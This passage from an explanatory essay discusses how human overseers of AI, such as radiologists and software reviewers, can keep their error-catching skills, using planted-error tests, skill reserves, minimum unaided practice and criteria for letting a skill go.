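Φ(0.856 − 0.842) = Φ(0.014) = 50.6%

Staff don't need more skill to do this, but somebody has to deal with the extra false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 software changes are faulty, staff would catch about ten of them instead of four, but they would also wrongly flag 196 sound changes instead of 49.

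### Why retraining comes too late

Gan and Gan show why an organisation that plans to retrain its staff once the checker fails would still need a reserve of skill. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who begin at 1 fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps them.

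To still have a skill level of 1 at the last of these four decisions, they must start with enough to survive three periods of loss:

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372

They therefore need about 37% more skill than the work requires. This reserve can be smaller if trained people are already due to arrive, if staff regain skill by checking unaided during the failure, or if the organisation can postpone its decisions, as a software company often can with an update. A hospital can't leave urgent scans unread for months while its radiologists practise.

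The 10% loss and the four-period delay are also invented. To calculate its own reserve, an organisation would have to test its staff repeatedly and find out how fast they lose skill and how long they take to regain it.

### Testing people with planted errors

Real errors are often too rare to test people with, and the ones people miss may never be discovered. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in cases already verified. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether she found them. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people correct planted AI errors and how long they spend checking. Testers also have to count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

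Planted errors can give an overseer a record of her accuracy that doesn't depend on the AI. Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong labels among scans with confirmed diagnoses, and a radiologist flags 40 of them. She now knows she catches 80% of errors like these. If she had treated the AI's labels as the answer key, she would have counted all 40 catches as mistakes. If she also writes down how sure she is each time, she can use Roush's rule to correct her confidence. The record gives her good reason either to trust herself or to ask a colleague to check her work.

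The hospital should also test the radiologist without AI. If she finds 80% of the tumours when reading alone but only 50% when the AI shows her a wrong label, she still has the skill but isn't using it, and more practice at reading scans may not help. If she finds 50% in both tests, following the label isn't the main problem.

Gan and Gan would also test the checker separately. In the middle row of their table, staff have a d′ of 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it. Squaring these gives 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25 to the squared d′. If the checker's own squared d′ is also 6.25, staff are making full use of it. If it is higher, staff may be deferring to the checker or making the same mistakes as it does. Repeating the test on current work would show whether the checker had got worse.

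Such tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ for the middle organisation is about 0.25, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. That is precise enough to show staff are far below a 90% target, but not to detect a loss of skill from one period to the next. To detect that loss, organisations would have to combine results from many people or repeat the tests over a long time.

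Planted errors can also mislead overseers about how often the AI is wrong. The overseer in the worked example is right 80% of the time and checks an AI that is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 ordinary cases, she is right in only eight of her 206 disagreements with it, or 4%. If the hospital adds 50 planted errors and she catches 40, she is right in 48 of 246 disagreements, or 20%. She might then overrule the AI too readily in ordinary cases, so the hospital should report her results on planted errors and ordinary cases separately. It also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

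It is less clear whether planted errors help people keep their skills. Gan and Gan cite a medical education review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But the 747 pilots whose training had included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed in new ways. Overseers who learn to recognise the usual planted errors could likewise score well on tests but miss unfamiliar errors. Varying the planted errors would help, but a test still can't include kinds of error nobody has thought of.

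### Setting a minimum amount of practice

Tests can reveal that people are losing a skill, but people usually need practice to keep it. Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence that auditors who worked mainly with decision-support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. They suggest that people who share a task with AI should regularly do it without the AI, though they know of no studies on whether such training prevents the loss of skill.

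American reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts. Gan and Gan suggest a similar rule that would require a minimum amount of checking without AI. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to detect, not on hours. For example, if radiologists who read 20 scans a week without AI stayed above the required detection rate and those who read five did not, the hospital would set the minimum between five and 20.

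Unaided practice is slower, and it could harm patients if doctors miss tumours that the AI would have found. A hospital can avoid this harm by having the AI read each practice scan after the radiologist records her answer. She may read less carefully if she knows the AI will check her work, but the hospital can check for this by comparing her recorded answers with later biopsies.

The reactor rules don't show how much practice is enough for other work, or that requiring a minimum amount would preserve people's ability to catch an AI's errors. To find out, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training. If those teams stayed as good at catching errors without the tool while the others got worse, the training would be worth paying for.

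### When people can let a skill go

Some skills may not be worth this effort. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), a Newsweek article, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, they no longer need that skill, because technology now lets them treat many of those complications without open surgery.

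This is one surgeon's recollection, but the reasoning is sound where it applies. Surgeons could give up the old skill because they had gained another way to deal with the problems it used to solve. Better keyhole surgery alone wouldn't have been enough if complications still required opening the abdomen. The change took many years, during which patients with complications still needed surgeons who had the old skill.

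Buijsman and colleagues compare AI systems with calculators. People have become worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. AI systems are less reliable, and their errors are often hard to see. Children still learn arithmetic without a calculator because it gives them a general understanding of numbers. Programmers may similarly need to learn to code to understand how programs fail, even if they later leave most of the coding to AI.

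An organisation can therefore let people lose a checking skill if something else will catch the errors, or if it can safely stop work until help arrives. A formal proof may replace a programmer's line-by-line check for the errors that the proof rules out. A second AI may replace a radiologist's check if it reliably finds the tumours that the first one misses. If tests with planted errors show that human checkers catch no more than they would by flagging cases at random, keeping them in the role only gives false reassurance.

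Outperforming people on average isn't enough for an AI to meet this standard. The overseer in the worked example was less accurate than the AI but could still flag four of its five errors. At the event where Chehade spoke, Eric Poon of Duke Health said, "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital where this is true still depends on skills its doctors may be losing. It should find out how well its doctors work without the AI before deciding which skills to give up.
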